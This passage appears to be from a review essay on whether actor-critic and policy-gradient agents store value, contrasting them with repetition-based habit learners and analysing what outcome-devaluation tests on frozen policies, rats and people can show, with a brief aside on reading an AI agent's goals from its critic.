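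Training can give two equally good actions different probabilities. For example, an agent that starts with equal preferences gets 2.25 drops on average. If it happens to try the third action first, the advantage is 0.75, and with a learning rate of 1 the probability of that action rises from 25% to 41%. Each of the others falls to about 20%, including the equally good fourth action. Plain policy gradient changes preferences in proportion to probability, so the next update will on average add 0.24 to the third preference and only 0.11 to the fourth. Training therefore tends to widen the lead that the third action gained by chance. The widening slows as the agent's average approaches 3 drops, because the advantage of both actions then approaches zero.

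This depends on the training rule, however. Exact natural policy gradient would add the same amount to both preferences, since its updates don't depend on probability. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, a table of preferences would settle at 1, 2, 3 and 3, each plus the same constant. The agent would then take the four actions about 5%, 15%, 40% and 40% of the time, and anyone who knew α could recover every difference in juice. Hayden and Niv's claim therefore holds for many actors, but not all.

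They also say that nobody could get action values from the critic, because it averages over the available actions, but this is true only of the critic on its own. Someone who knew where each action leads could add the immediate reward to the critic's estimate for the next situation. In the lever box, pressing gives no immediate reward but leads to a waiting pellet, which the critic values at 0.8, so the action value of pressing is 0.8.

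Part of the disagreement comes from the word "value". Hayden and Niv use it for the worth of a single item, measured on one scale that covers all goods and does not shift with the alternatives on offer. They say they mean the reward itself, not the expected sum of future rewards that reinforcement learning calls value. An actor's preferences don't meet this definition even in the best case, because they aren't on a scale shared across situations. They could still hold differences in Q, which is value in the wider sense.

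Hayden and Niv's definition does bring out one real difference between the two kinds of learner. They point out that a simple rule of thumb can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that gave each item one value and always picked the higher could never do this. An actor could, because it stores separate preferences for each situation, and "A or B" is a different situation from "B or C". Training on consistent rewards would normally prevent circular preferences, but the way an actor stores its preferences doesn't rule them out.

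### Value used only in training

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, agree that a policy-gradient learner does not store values for choosing actions, but they deny that this makes it value-free. To update its policy, the learner needs a measure of how successful each action was, and that measure is the action's value. This is why the policy-gradient formula contains Q. Even in REINFORCE, the total reward that scales each update is a single-sample estimate of Q. Fox and Loewenstein call such estimates "volatile" because the learner discards them after each episode.

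They suggest that the standard experiments have obscured this. Many studies of choice use bandit tasks, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and affects nothing later. Reward and value are then the same number, so a learner appears to need only the reward. In the lever box, the two differ. At the start of a trial, pressing the lever and going to the tray both give an immediate reward of 0. A learner that scaled its updates by immediate reward would learn to collect a waiting pellet, but its preferences at the start of a trial would never change, so it would keep pressing the lever half the time. To learn to press, it needs either the reward from the rest of the trial or a critic that assigns a higher value to a waiting pellet than to an empty tray.

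Fox and Loewenstein also question whether policy-gradient models are simpler. Such a model may have fewer parameters for a researcher to fit, since it needs no rule for turning values into choices. But a REINFORCE learner has to remember a whole episode before it can update, whereas a value-based learner can update after every step. (An actor-critic agent can do so too, at the cost of storing the critic.)

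In their view, any method that pursues the standard goal of reinforcement learning will involve value somewhere, because that goal is defined as the expected total of future reward. Researchers who doubt that brains use value should therefore ask whether animals have such a goal, for example whether they are indifferent to risk. This question doesn't arise for an artificial agent, because its developers chose the goal.

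Sripada (2026) writes in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that actor-critic methods use value exclusively in the learning phase, whereas a learner with stored action values compares them when it decides. He counts both kinds of learner as support for his view that value is a common currency, a single scale on which an agent can weigh unlike goods such as food and safety. Leaving value out of the decision makes responses faster, which he thinks suits routine movements.

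The much weaker of Sripada's two replies to Hayden and Niv is that an optimal policy conveys information about value. His example is rock, paper, scissors, where a learner might end up playing each move a third of the time. These probabilities don't give the value of any move, but according to Sripada they convey that this mixture maximises expected value. They convey this only to someone who already knows that the policy is optimal. An untrained actor whose three preferences are all 0 also plays each move a third of the time. And a policy partway through training can favour the wrong action for thousands of updates, as in the three-action example of Mei and colleagues.

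His better reply concerns the rewards that drive the updates. Their totals determine the size and direction of each change to the policy, and they let the learner compare results from different episodes and combine rewards from different sources. A common currency is supposed to do this, and it's hard to see how a policy-gradient learner could learn without one.

But this argument is about training, and a policy could depend on value throughout training yet store very little of it. Another of Sripada's examples supports this. A planning system rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a policy-gradient system recommends B. The two outputs can't be compared directly because the policy assigns no values to the options. Sripada proposes that the brain rates the systems themselves by their past accuracy, speed and effort, and follows the one it rates higher. The brain would not need this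 step if the policy's output already contained values on the shared scale.

Training and choosing are easier to separate in a frozen policy than in an animal. Fox and Loewenstein argue that a policy-gradient agent includes the whole algorithm for updating and using its policy network, not just the network itself. This is reasonable for an animal that never stops learning. When developers freeze a policy, however, the part of the algorithm that used value no longer runs, and only the network is left. The agent was therefore trained using value but chooses without it, unless the network has learned to estimate value internally.

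### Learning by repetition

In the value-free account of habit, value has no direct role in learning either. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the learning rule for a habit model of this kind. Each action has a habit strength, H(s,a), which starts at 0.5. After a choice, the strength of the chosen action *a* moves towards 1 and the strength of every other action *b* moves towards 0:

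$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \kappa\,[1 - H(s,a)]$$

$$H(s,b) \leftarrow H(s,b) + \kappa\,[0 - H(s,b)]$$

Here κ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The equation has no term for reward, so with κ = 0.1, one pull of the left lever changes the two strengths from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, whether the pull brings food, nothing or an electric shock. A second pull raises the left lever's strength to 0.595. The steps get smaller as the strength approaches 1. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses a similar equation, taken from Miller and colleagues, with an adjustable ceiling in place of 1.

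Habit strength is in effect a running record of how often the agent has recently chosen each action. In Miller and colleagues' model, the record includes the goal-directed system's choices, so if that system pulls the left lever 60% of the time, the strengths settle near 0.6 for the left lever and 0.4 for the other.

This rule and policy gradient behave differently when two levers give equal rewards. Suppose both levers always give a reward of 1.0 and an actor pulls the left one 60% of the time. V is 1.0 and both advantages are zero, so the expected policy gradient is zero. If the critic is accurate, each individual update is also zero, and the agent stays at 60%.

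Suppose a repetition learner has habit strengths of 0.6 for the left lever and 0.4 for the right. It chooses by multiplying the strengths by a fixed number, here 5, and applying the softmax, so it pulls the left lever 73% of the time. Because 73% is higher than the left lever's strength of 0.6, that strength tends to rise, which makes left pulls more frequent still. The learner usually ends up pulling the left lever more than 99% of the time. It would do the same if the left lever gave a reward of 0.6 and the right lever 1.0, whereas policy gradient would move towards the right.

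Repetition does not always strengthen a habit in this way. With a multiplier of 1, habit strengths of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right produce left pulls only 55% of the time, so the habit fades back towards an even split. A frequent action can become increasingly entrenched only if choices respond strongly enough to habit strength, which for two actions means a multiplier above 2, or if another system keeps choosing it.

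### When policy gradient resembles repetition

Policy gradient differs most clearly from repetition when the critic is accurate. Without a critic or any other baseline (a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before each update), it can look much like repetition.

Suppose an agent chooses between the two levers, which give 1.0 and 0.6, with equal initial preferences and a learning rate of 1. It first pulls the right-hand lever, which gives 0.6. With no baseline, the update uses the full reward, so the preference for that lever rises by 0.3 and the other falls by 0.3. The probability of pulling the worse lever therefore rises from 50% to 65%. Any action with a positive reward would become more likely in the same way, because the learner has nothing to compare the reward with. With a critic that expected 0.8, the prediction error would be −0.2, and the probability would instead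 fall from 50% to 45%.

Without a baseline, pulling the left lever raises the left preference by 0.5, and pulling the right lever lowers it by 0.3. With the critic, either pull raises it by 0.1. Averaged over both levers, the two methods make the same change, but with the critic the change doesn't depend on which lever the agent happens to pull.

If every reward is 1.0, the update without a baseline has almost the same form as the repetition rule. The chosen action's preference rises by η(1 − π), and each other preference falls by η times that action's probability. Replacing π with H and η with κ gives the habit equations. The two rules can still differ in their average effect. An actor that pulls the left lever 60% of the time adds 0.4η to its preference on those trials and subtracts 0.6η on the rest, so the changes cancel on average and the preference drifts at random. A repetition learner's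 choice probability can be higher than its habit strength, so repetition can push the habit steadily in one direction.

Chance can still leave a policy with a lasting preference for a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call an agent's behaviour "committal" when a low baseline makes it more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. They tested natural policy gradient on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and the policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of them, from the smallest step size to the largest.

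Baselines are usually said to help by making updates less noisy, so Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that left the same amount of noise. The task had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose the worst one 88% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best action. Using the state value as the baseline, as an actor-critic method does, also kept runs from settling on a suboptimal action, although some were slow.

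*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) starts from an earlier proof that natural policy gradient can get stuck permanently when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline. The sampled version of this method divides the reward by the probability of the chosen action before adding it to that action's preference. In the two-lever example, one pull of the worse lever adds 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 to its preference and raises its probability from 50% to 77%. A second pull raises it to 88% and a third to 93%. Multiplying the probabilities of pulling the worse lever on each successive trial gives about a 29% chance that the agent never pulls the better one.

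Subtracting the state value as a baseline removes this trap. The paper proves that, with a suitable learning rate, the agent reaches the best action with probability 1 in one-step tasks. The updates can still be extremely noisy, since their variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. The paper concludes that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive.

The critic doesn't have to be accurate for this. On the two levers, any estimate between 0.6 and 1.0 gives the better lever a positive prediction error and the worse one a negative error. An estimate below 0.6 makes both errors positive, and the actor again strengthens whatever it tries. This is the case at first for a critic that starts near zero in a task with positive rewards, so some of the actor's early preferences may mostly reflect which actions it happened to try first. Later training would normally correct these preferences,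 but a frozen policy could keep them if the actor had almost stopped trying the alternatives by then.

### Values in the critic or the actor

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have a similar argument about where an agent's values are. They use "values" more loosely, to mean what the agent cares about.

According to one proposal, human preferences are largely the estimates of a critic in the brain. An AI system built in the same way might be easier to align, because developers could read or edit its critic directly instead of guessing its goals from its behaviour.

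Opponents answer with the example of heroin. Most people would find the drug intensely rewarding if they took it, yet they don't want it and take care to avoid it. On this view, the avoidance is learned over a lifetime and stored in the actor, so someone who inferred a person's preferences from their reward system alone would get them wrong. Defenders of the proposal reply that the critic trained the actor. They add that when people think through the consequences of taking heroin, the critic rates the outcomes they imagine, including addiction, and so affects the decision directly.

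Alex Turner makes a related argument about artificial agents in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and an agent trained this way need not end up wanting reward.

Sripada's distinction between learning and deciding explains much of this disagreement. The proposal to read an agent's goals from its critic is most plausible when the critic runs as the agent decides, as in Yang and colleagues' search method for robot arms, and much less plausible when the actor is deployed alone. Developers could still study a saved copy of the critic, but editing the copy would not affect the agent unless they resumed training. The heroin example does not show that the actor contains an estimate of value, because a low preference for taking the drug would be enough to produce the avoidance.

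### What can be recovered from each learner

A value difference can be recovered even from a learner that never received a reward signal, so recoverable value can't be the test of whether a policy is value-free. Suppose a goal-directed system chooses between the levers worth 1.0 and 0.6 with the probabilities that an entropy bonus of α = 0.2 would produce, 88% and 12%. A repetition learner that only counts these choices will end up with habit strengths close to 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the logarithm of their ratio by 0.2 gives about 0.4, the correct difference in reward. This difference is recoverable because the repetition learner copied choices that depended on value.

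Conversely, an actor trained entirely on prediction errors may yield no usable values, as in Hayden and Niv's juice example. How a learner was trained, what it uses to choose and what someone could recover from its stored numbers are separate matters, and the table lists each of them for four learners.

| Learner | What taught it | What it uses to choose | What someone could recover from it |
|---|---|---|---|
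| Q-learner | Prediction errors in its own action values | Its estimate of Q for each action | Q for every action, comparable across situations |
| Actor with critic | Prediction errors based on the critic's V(s) | Action preferences | V(s) from the critic, and also Q if an entropy bonus of known size has let the preferences settle |
| Actor alone | The same prediction errors, before deletion of the critic | Action preferences | Differences in Q within a situation, under the same conditions; otherwise only which actions it favours |
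| Repetition learner | Past choices, whichever system made them | Habit strengths | How often the agent recently chose each action; differences in value only if those choices depended on value in a known way |

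## What an outcome-devaluation test can show once the critic is gone

One can work out the result of an outcome-devaluation test on a frozen policy without running the experiment. As with a rat, an experimenter would train the actor, make the pellet worthless and count lever presses.

### A result fixed in advance

A frozen policy computes its action probabilities from its weights and its current input. Making the pellet worthless changes neither, unless the input carries information about the pellet's worth. Suppose an experimenter makes two copies of a frozen actor and devalues the pellet for only one of them. At the lever, both copies have the same weights and receive the same input, so they press with the same probability. The same holds at every later step, as in Salla and Stepputtis's proof about the critic's outputs, so the two copies press equally often on average.

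This argument holds however the weights were learned. A frozen Q-learner would keep its high estimate for pressing, a frozen actor its preference, and a frozen repetition learner its habit strength, so all three would keep pressing. A result favours one account over another only if it is more likely under that account. Here persistence is certain under both the cached-value account and the value-free account, so someone who found them equally plausible before the test should still do so afterwards.

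A rat that learned during the devaluation stage that the food had become bad could have stopped working for it, so its persistence is more informative than a frozen actor's. Experimenters can check whether the rat learned this by offering it the food on its own and seeing whether it refuses. A frozen actor learned nothing at that stage, so it persists because the experimenter froze it.

Even when an agent can learn, persisting with a devalued action does not show which kind of habit it has. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an agent with cached action values and a separate planning system, trained for either 40 or 240 trials before devaluation. After 240 training trials, devaluation did not immediately change the agent's behaviour. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* produces the same persistence from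 repetition. In that model, past choices give the devalued action a head start in each decision, so the agent sometimes selects it by mistake. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes more generally that goals, habits or a mixture of both can produce the same action, which makes the source hard to infer from behaviour alone.

### The lever box with a worthless pellet

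While the critic is still learning, the pellet's new value can reach the actor through it. Suppose the agent in the earlier lever box now presses the lever and collects the pellet almost every time, with γ = 0.9. The critic estimates a value of 1 at the tray, where a pellet is waiting, and 0.9 at the lever, one step earlier.

The experimenters now repeatedly place the agent at the tray with a pellet that has become worth 0. Each pellet produces a negative prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's estimate for the tray falls below 0.01 after 44 pellets. Its estimate for the lever stays at 0.9 because the agent has not been back there. Daw and colleagues note in their chapter on the basal ganglia that relearning such values typically takes several complete trips from the decision to the outcome.

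Back at the lever, the agent presses. A pellet drops into the tray behind a clear cover, so the agent can see it but can't take it. The prediction error for the press is:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{tray}) - V(\text{lever}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.9 = -0.9$$

For a control agent whose pellet kept its worth, it is:

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$$

The agent that lost its pellet is as likely as the control to press once, but less likely to press again. A frozen actor computes no prediction error, so it is as likely to press on the thousandth trial as on the first.

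The drop after one press can be very small. Under plain policy gradient, the change in a preference is proportional to 1 − π, so the preference changes little in an actor that already presses 99% of the time. With a learning rate of 1, an error of −0.9 lowers that actor's probability of pressing from 99% to 98.98%, but would lower a 90% probability to about 88%. Long training can therefore make an actor that is still learning look habitual simply because its probabilities are close to 0 and 1.

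The result depends on the clear cover. In a strict extinction test no pellet drops, so pressing leads to an empty tray, which both agents' critics value at 0. Both agents then get an error of −0.9 and press less, with no difference between them. This critic can change the actor's behavior to reflect the pellet's lower value only if pressing still leads to the situation whose value fell.

Whether pressing declines also depends on the agent's alternatives. Going straight to the empty tray earns nothing either, so a critic that predicts 0.9 gives both actions an error of −0.9. Because the two actions earn the same reward, the policy gradient averaged over them is zero. Pressing would decline steadily only if it carried a penalty for effort or if the agent had a better alternative, such as a rest worth 0.1.

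### Four ways to set up the agent

The test is informative only if the pellet's new worth can affect the agent's choice. The table compares the agent in each of four set-ups with a control agent whose pellet kept its worth.

| Set-up | How the pellet's new worth can reach the choice | First choice at the lever | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen actor | It can't | Same as control | Same as control |
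| Actor and critic still learning | The critic learns it at the tray, and a press then brings a negative prediction error | Same as control | Each press that leads to the devalued pellet makes pressing less likely |
| Critic kept and consulted at choice | The agent looks ahead from the press to the tray and uses the critic's estimate there | Pressing loses its advantage at once | As for the first choice |
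| Frozen policy that observes the outcome's current worth | Through its input | Can change at once, if the worth varied during training | Follow the input |

An agent that uses its critic must predict that pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, then multiply the critic's estimate for that situation, 0, by 0.9. Yang and colleagues' search method for robot arms uses its critic in roughly this way. A critic that stored action values would be less useful here, because the devaluation took place at the tray and its estimate for pressing would still be 0.9. The critic also has to keep learning during the devaluation. If developers froze it along with the actor, its estimate for the tray would still be 1, and the agent would fail the test despite using it.

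A policy that observes the pellet's worth can pass the test without any estimate of value. Suppose the pellet was worth 1 on some training trials and 0 on others, the agent's input included this number, and resting was the better choice when the pellet was worth 0. The agent could learn one set of preferences for each case. A repetition learner could do the same by copying a goal-directed system in both cases. If the pellet had always been worth 1 in training, the policy would not have learned how to respond to a 0. Some recurrent networks can adapt without an explicit number, as in Jensen's two-lever task.

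An agent can also pass without searching through a model of the task. Daw and colleagues mention an alternative, the successor representation, which caches expected outcomes instead of values. In the lever box, an agent using it would store that pressing tends to lead to a pellet and combine this with the pellet's current worth, so it would stop preferring the lever as soon as the pellet became worthless. But if the experimenters disconnected the lever from the pellet dispenser, the stored expectation would be out of date, and the agent would keep pressing until it had relearned what pressing leads to.

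### Devaluation tests on trained networks

No published devaluation test appears to have used a frozen actor without its critic. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*. They used soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus, to train a simulated robot with a camera to escape from a T-shaped maze. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. After 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 training steps, they cut the reward at the left exit to zero. They also changed the goal image, a picture of the place the robot should reach, from the view at the left exit to the view at the right.

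Han and colleagues looked at the first two trials after the change in each of 50 training runs. After 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training, many robots switched to the right exit. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, far fewer did. Robots with longer training also took longer to relearn the task fully. The pattern resembles the rats' greater persistence after more training, but its cause is easier to trace. The robot computes a habitual intention from what it sees and a goal-directed intention from the goal image, then averages the two, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance). If the habitual intention has a third of the other's standard deviation, it gets nine times the weight. Long training made the habitual intention more precise, so it pulled the robot towards the old exit.

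The robot's critic, a value network, takes no part in these choices because it runs only during training, as an earlier version of the work explains (*Habits and Goals in Synergy*, 2023). In that version, Han, Li and colleagues also tested whether robots could pursue goals they had never trained on, such as seeing as much of one colour as possible, and the success rates were between 97% and 100%. The robot's weights stayed fixed during these tests while it searched for an intention that fitted the goal.

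Like a deployed actor, the 2024 robot chooses without its critic. But it received a new goal image showing where to go, and its weights kept changing throughout the experiment. Its persistence after long training shows how this particular blend of habit and goal works. A frozen actor with no goal image would have gone left however long it had been trained.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, ran a related test called contingency degradation, in which the reward keeps its value but starts to arrive whether or not the agent presses the lever. Their agent has two networks. The control policy chooses the actions and trains by an actor-critic method. The default policy learns by copying the control policy, which is penalized for departing from the default. The longer the agent had trained while the reward depended on pressing, the more slowly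 it stopped pressing after the change.

Moskovitz and colleagues then removed the default policy, which weakened the effect of long training. Much of the persistence had therefore come from a network that learned by copying choices. This is close to what the value-free account describes, although a critic had trained the policy that the network copied. Counting presses in the intact agent could not have revealed where the persistence came from. Finding that out required intervening inside the agent, which was possible only because the default policy was a separate part that could be removed.

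In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents but do not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. In a separate phase, they would either set the reward for an outcome to zero without announcing it or tell the copies that the outcome had become worthless. They would then test both copies without feedback. The unannounced version can work only if the agent's weights change during the separate phase or it carries some record of that phase into the test. Otherwise, as with the frozen actor, the devaluation cannot affect the agent's behavior in the test.

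Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour to settle little even in a well-designed test, since a network can solve a simple task in many ways. They put more weight on the effect of silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. This should make the agent sensitive to devaluation again if an overly strong habit was masking intact knowledge of the outcome, but not if the agent's knowledge of which action earns which outcome was weak. They note that this requires an agent whose goal-directed and habit components researchers can tell apart. An actor alone may have only one pathway from situation to action, and silencing it would stop the actor from choosing sensibly.

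### Other reasons for persistence

Persistence has more than one possible explanation, even in animals and agents that can respond to devaluation. They may be planning in units larger than a single action. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) suggests that long training joins actions together. A rat in a lever box repeatedly presses the lever, goes to the tray, eats and presses again. After enough repetitions, going to the tray and then pressing the lever becomes a single unit. The rat still chooses the unit by its expected result, but it no longer considers the food it gets partway through, so the unit keeps its value when the food is devalued.

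Dezfouli and colleagues predicted that this persistence would fade during a long extinction test. Units save time, and time is worth less when no food is coming, so the rats should go back to considering each action. They trained 20 rats until each had earned about 450 sugar-solution rewards, then made half of them averse to the solution. In the first five minutes of the test, the two groups pressed about equally often. In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the others. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the rats may instead have treated the absence of food as a change of context. Either way, a group can look insensitive at first and sensitive a few minutes later, whereas two copies of a frozen actor would never diverge like this.

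Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, looked for a way to tell action sequences from cached values in people. They started from a widely used task with two choices per trial. The first choice, left or right, usually leads to its own screen but sometimes leads to the other one. A second choice on that screen may then win money. Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on the unusual screen, chooses right there and wins. A learner with cached values becomes more likely to start with left again, because left was followed by a win. A planner becomes more likely to start with right, because that usually leads to the winning screen.

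A planner that chooses whole sequences can behave like a learner with cached values. In the original task, every win ends on the same screen, so the planner may learn only that "left, then right" led to a win and repeat it. Morris and Cushman replaced winning or losing with scores from −5 to 5 and gave each second choice its own end point, whose value changed over time. In this version, the planner should identify which end point had a high score and choose the sequence that usually reaches it, while a learner with cached values should still repeat its first choice. The participants' choices showed signs of both cached values and planned sequences, so neither explanation was enough on its own. These signs are adjustments from one trial to the next, so the task would reveal neither mechanism in a frozen policy unless the policy's input included recent rewards.

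A planner that considers every action can also keep pressing the lever if it treats the devaluation as irrelevant to the lever. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated such a planner, with no cached values or habits. It sorts its experiences into contexts and keeps a separate record for each context of what leads to what. The agent had 30 trials of pressing for food, followed by trials in which eating the food led to illness. It then pressed much less than a control agent if the illness trials had taken place in the same surroundings as the lever training, but about as often if they had taken place in different surroundings.

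In the second case, the agent had one record in which food led to pleasure and another in which it led to illness. When it faced the lever again, it inferred that it was back in the first context and planned accordingly, but it refused the food when offered it without the lever. Experimenters had taken continued pressing for food that was refused when offered as evidence against planning. Garrett and colleagues also found that longer training on the lever could lead the agent to separate the two contexts even without an obvious change of surroundings. A network that kept learning during devaluation might separate training from devaluation in the same way if its inputs differed between the two stages.

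An animal may also keep working for a food because it has not yet learned that the food is now worth less to it. In Balleine and colleagues' experiment with the lever and the chain, rats that were no longer hungry still performed the first of the two actions. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adds that they performed it less if they had previously eaten some of the pellets while full. Most researchers conclude that the rats had to learn what the pellet was worth to them when full. Daw and colleagues propose instead that the rats' planning system had already lowered its estimate, but that this estimate was so uncertain that the habit system, whose estimate was more certain, controlled behavior until the rats had tried the pellets while full. On either explanation, the rats' behavior depended on what they had been able to learn, and a frozen actor cannot learn.

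### Tests that could separate the accounts

A more useful test would compare situations where the two accounts predict different behaviour from the finished policy. Their predictions rarely differ in ordinary training, because actions with a high advantage soon become frequent. An experimenter can separate advantage from frequency by choosing the agent's actions during part of training, then freezing the agent and letting it choose.

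An experimenter can vary frequency while holding advantage fixed by using two levers that both give a reward of 1.0. First, the critic learns these rewards while the actor stays at 50% for each lever. The experimenter then makes the agent pull the left lever on 80% of trials. Every pull gives exactly the reward the critic predicted, so the prediction errors are zero and the actor stays at 50%. A repetition learner would end up with habit strengths near 0.8 and 0.2. With the multiplier of 5 used earlier, it would pull the left lever about 95% of the time once free to choose. The critic has to be accurate before the forced pulls begin. If it still predicted 0, each pull would produce a positive error, and the actor would also come to favour the left lever.

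To vary advantage while holding frequency fixed, the experimenter makes the agent pull each lever equally often in two rooms. In the first room the left lever gives 1.0 and the right gives 0.6. In the second they give 1.0 and 0.96. The repetition learner forms equally strong habits for both levers, so it has no preference in either room. In the first room the critic's estimate is the average, 0.8, so a left pull produces an error of +0.2 and a right pull an error of −0.2. With a learning rate of 1, each pair of pulls widens the gap between the actor's preferences by about 0.4. After ten pairs, the actor would choose the left lever about 98% of the time. In the second room the errors are a tenth as large, so the actor would choose the left lever about 60% of the time.

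| Training with forced choices | Actor trained by an accurate critic | Repetition learner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, left lever pulled on 80% of trials | No preference | Left about 95% |
| Rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, each lever pulled ten times | Left about 98% | No preference |
| Rewards of 1.0 and 0.96, each lever pulled ten times | Left about 60% | No preference |

These comparisons show which rule trained the policy, and the experimenter can run them on a frozen copy. They don't show whether the policy computes an estimate of reward as it runs. Finding such an estimate would require measuring the network's activity, then intervening to see whether the estimate affects the policy's choices.

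Another approach is to restore the critic after devaluation and let the actor learn again. If the critic had held the information needed to adjust, the speed of relearning should depend on which critic the experimenter attaches. In the lever example, there are three obvious critics to try.

| Critic attached to the actor | Estimate at the tray | Estimate at the lever | Error on the first press |
|---|---|---|---|
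| Saved critic, after learning at the tray that the pellet is worthless | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Saved critic, as it was at the end of training | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New critic with no training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first critic starts to discourage pressing immediately. The second does so only after the agent has collected a worthless pellet, which lowers the critic's estimate for the tray from 1 to 0.9, so the next press brings an error of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. The new critic never gives a negative error for pressing as long as its estimates stay at 0. If a rest worth 0.1 were available, the actor would stop pressing only after it had tried resting and found it better. A repetition learner would respond in the same way to all three critics, since its learning rule does not use prediction errors.

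Suppose instead that an actor stopped pressing quickly with the new critic attached, before it had tried resting. Prediction errors could not explain that, and the experimenter would have reason to look inside the actor for something that tracks outcomes. If the actor and critic share a trunk, the experimenter would also need to freeze the trunk's weights while the critic learns at the tray. Otherwise the critic's updates to the trunk could change the actor's preferences directly, and the agent might press less before the actor had received any prediction errors.

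### Persistence and goals valued for themselves

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it leads to something else, as pressing a lever leads to a pellet. A frozen actor may keep pressing after the pellet has lost its worth. The preference for pressing that it learned in training, when pressing led to something good, is enough to explain this behaviour, so we can't conclude that the actor now values pressing for itself.

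A strong habit doesn't require a high stored value for the action. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, and Dayan suggests the fall to 0 as a model of how a deliberate action becomes a habit. An actor that stored advantages would hold about 0 for pressing and −0.9 for going to the empty tray, so the agent would press because the alternative has a lower advantage.

An agent that still has its critic can more convincingly appear to pursue a new goal. Suppose that after devaluation the experimenters put it in a corridor it has never visited, with a door that leads to the lever. The critic's estimate for the corridor is 0, so opening the door produces a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. The agent therefore learns a new action, opening the door, to reach a lever that now produces only worthless pellets. Animals show a similar effect in secondary conditioning, where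 a cue that used to predict food can itself reward new learning. Dayan notes that this effect survives devaluation of the food.

The critic's estimate for the lever is only out of date, so the agent still does not value the lever for itself. Each press that leads to a worthless pellet lowers the estimate by a tenth, and after seven presses it has fallen by more than half. The agent's reason to open the door weakens as the estimate falls. If the agent valued pressing for itself, discovering that it led to nothing else of value should not have reduced the lever's value in this way.

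To show that an agent has come to value an instrumental goal for its own sake, an experimenter would first have to give it every chance to learn that pressing the lever leads to nothing worthwhile. If the agent then found new ways to reach the lever when the usual one was blocked, or gave up other rewards to press it, its persistence would start to count as evidence of a new goal. A frozen actor can't meet the first condition because it can't learn that the pellet has lost its value. If it had trained on many layouts, it might still reach the lever by an unfamiliar path, but it would take the same path if the pellet were still worth 1, so this wouldn't be evidence of a new goal.

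## Evidence from animals and people on separating policy from value

Neuroscientists can record and strengthen the signals that seem to train a brain, and temporarily silence small regions with drugs, though they can't freeze the brain or delete its critic. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) reviews the usual mapping of actor-critic learning onto the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. In this mapping, the ventral (lower) striatum is the critic, the outer part of the dorsal (upper) striatum is the actor, and dopamine carries the prediction error to both. If that mapping is right and a policy can run without the values that trained it, changing the dopamine signal should alter later choices but not the current one, and silencing the critic after training should not immediately change the animal's behavior.

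### Signals that train preferences

A prediction error could train an estimate of each action's value or directly train a preference between actions. The two kinds of learner often behave alike. In *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update Rather than Value Prediction* (2011), Li and Daw distinguished them by scanning people's brains during a gambling task. Participants chose between two options whose chances of paying out changed independently. After each choice, they saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid.

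Suppose both options pay 1 and the participant expected 0.7 from each. A learner that stores values has two errors of +0.3 to correct, while one that stores only a preference has nothing to correct, because neither option paid more than the other. Li and Daw found that striatal activity responded in opposite directions to the payout received and the payout from the unchosen option, and did not vary with the expected payout. This is more consistent with a signal that trains an actor's preferences than with one that updates separate action values.

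The evidence on this point is mixed, however. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (2017) used higher-resolution scans and did find errors in action values in the striatum of people who had learned its task well, although one cluster in the right ventral striatum fell just short of significance. Li and Daw's task was also unusual in that the missed payout could serve as a baseline, as V(s) does in an actor-critic agent, so the striatum may have had little need for a critic's estimate. In addition, the signal that trains preferences need not be the one the brain uses to choose.

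### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied how nine thirsty mice learned a simple task. A half-second tone sounded, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after it ended. The water came whatever the mouse did, but a mouse could collect it sooner by licking in advance and by reacting quickly when it arrived. Over 800 trials, the mice got faster at collecting the water.

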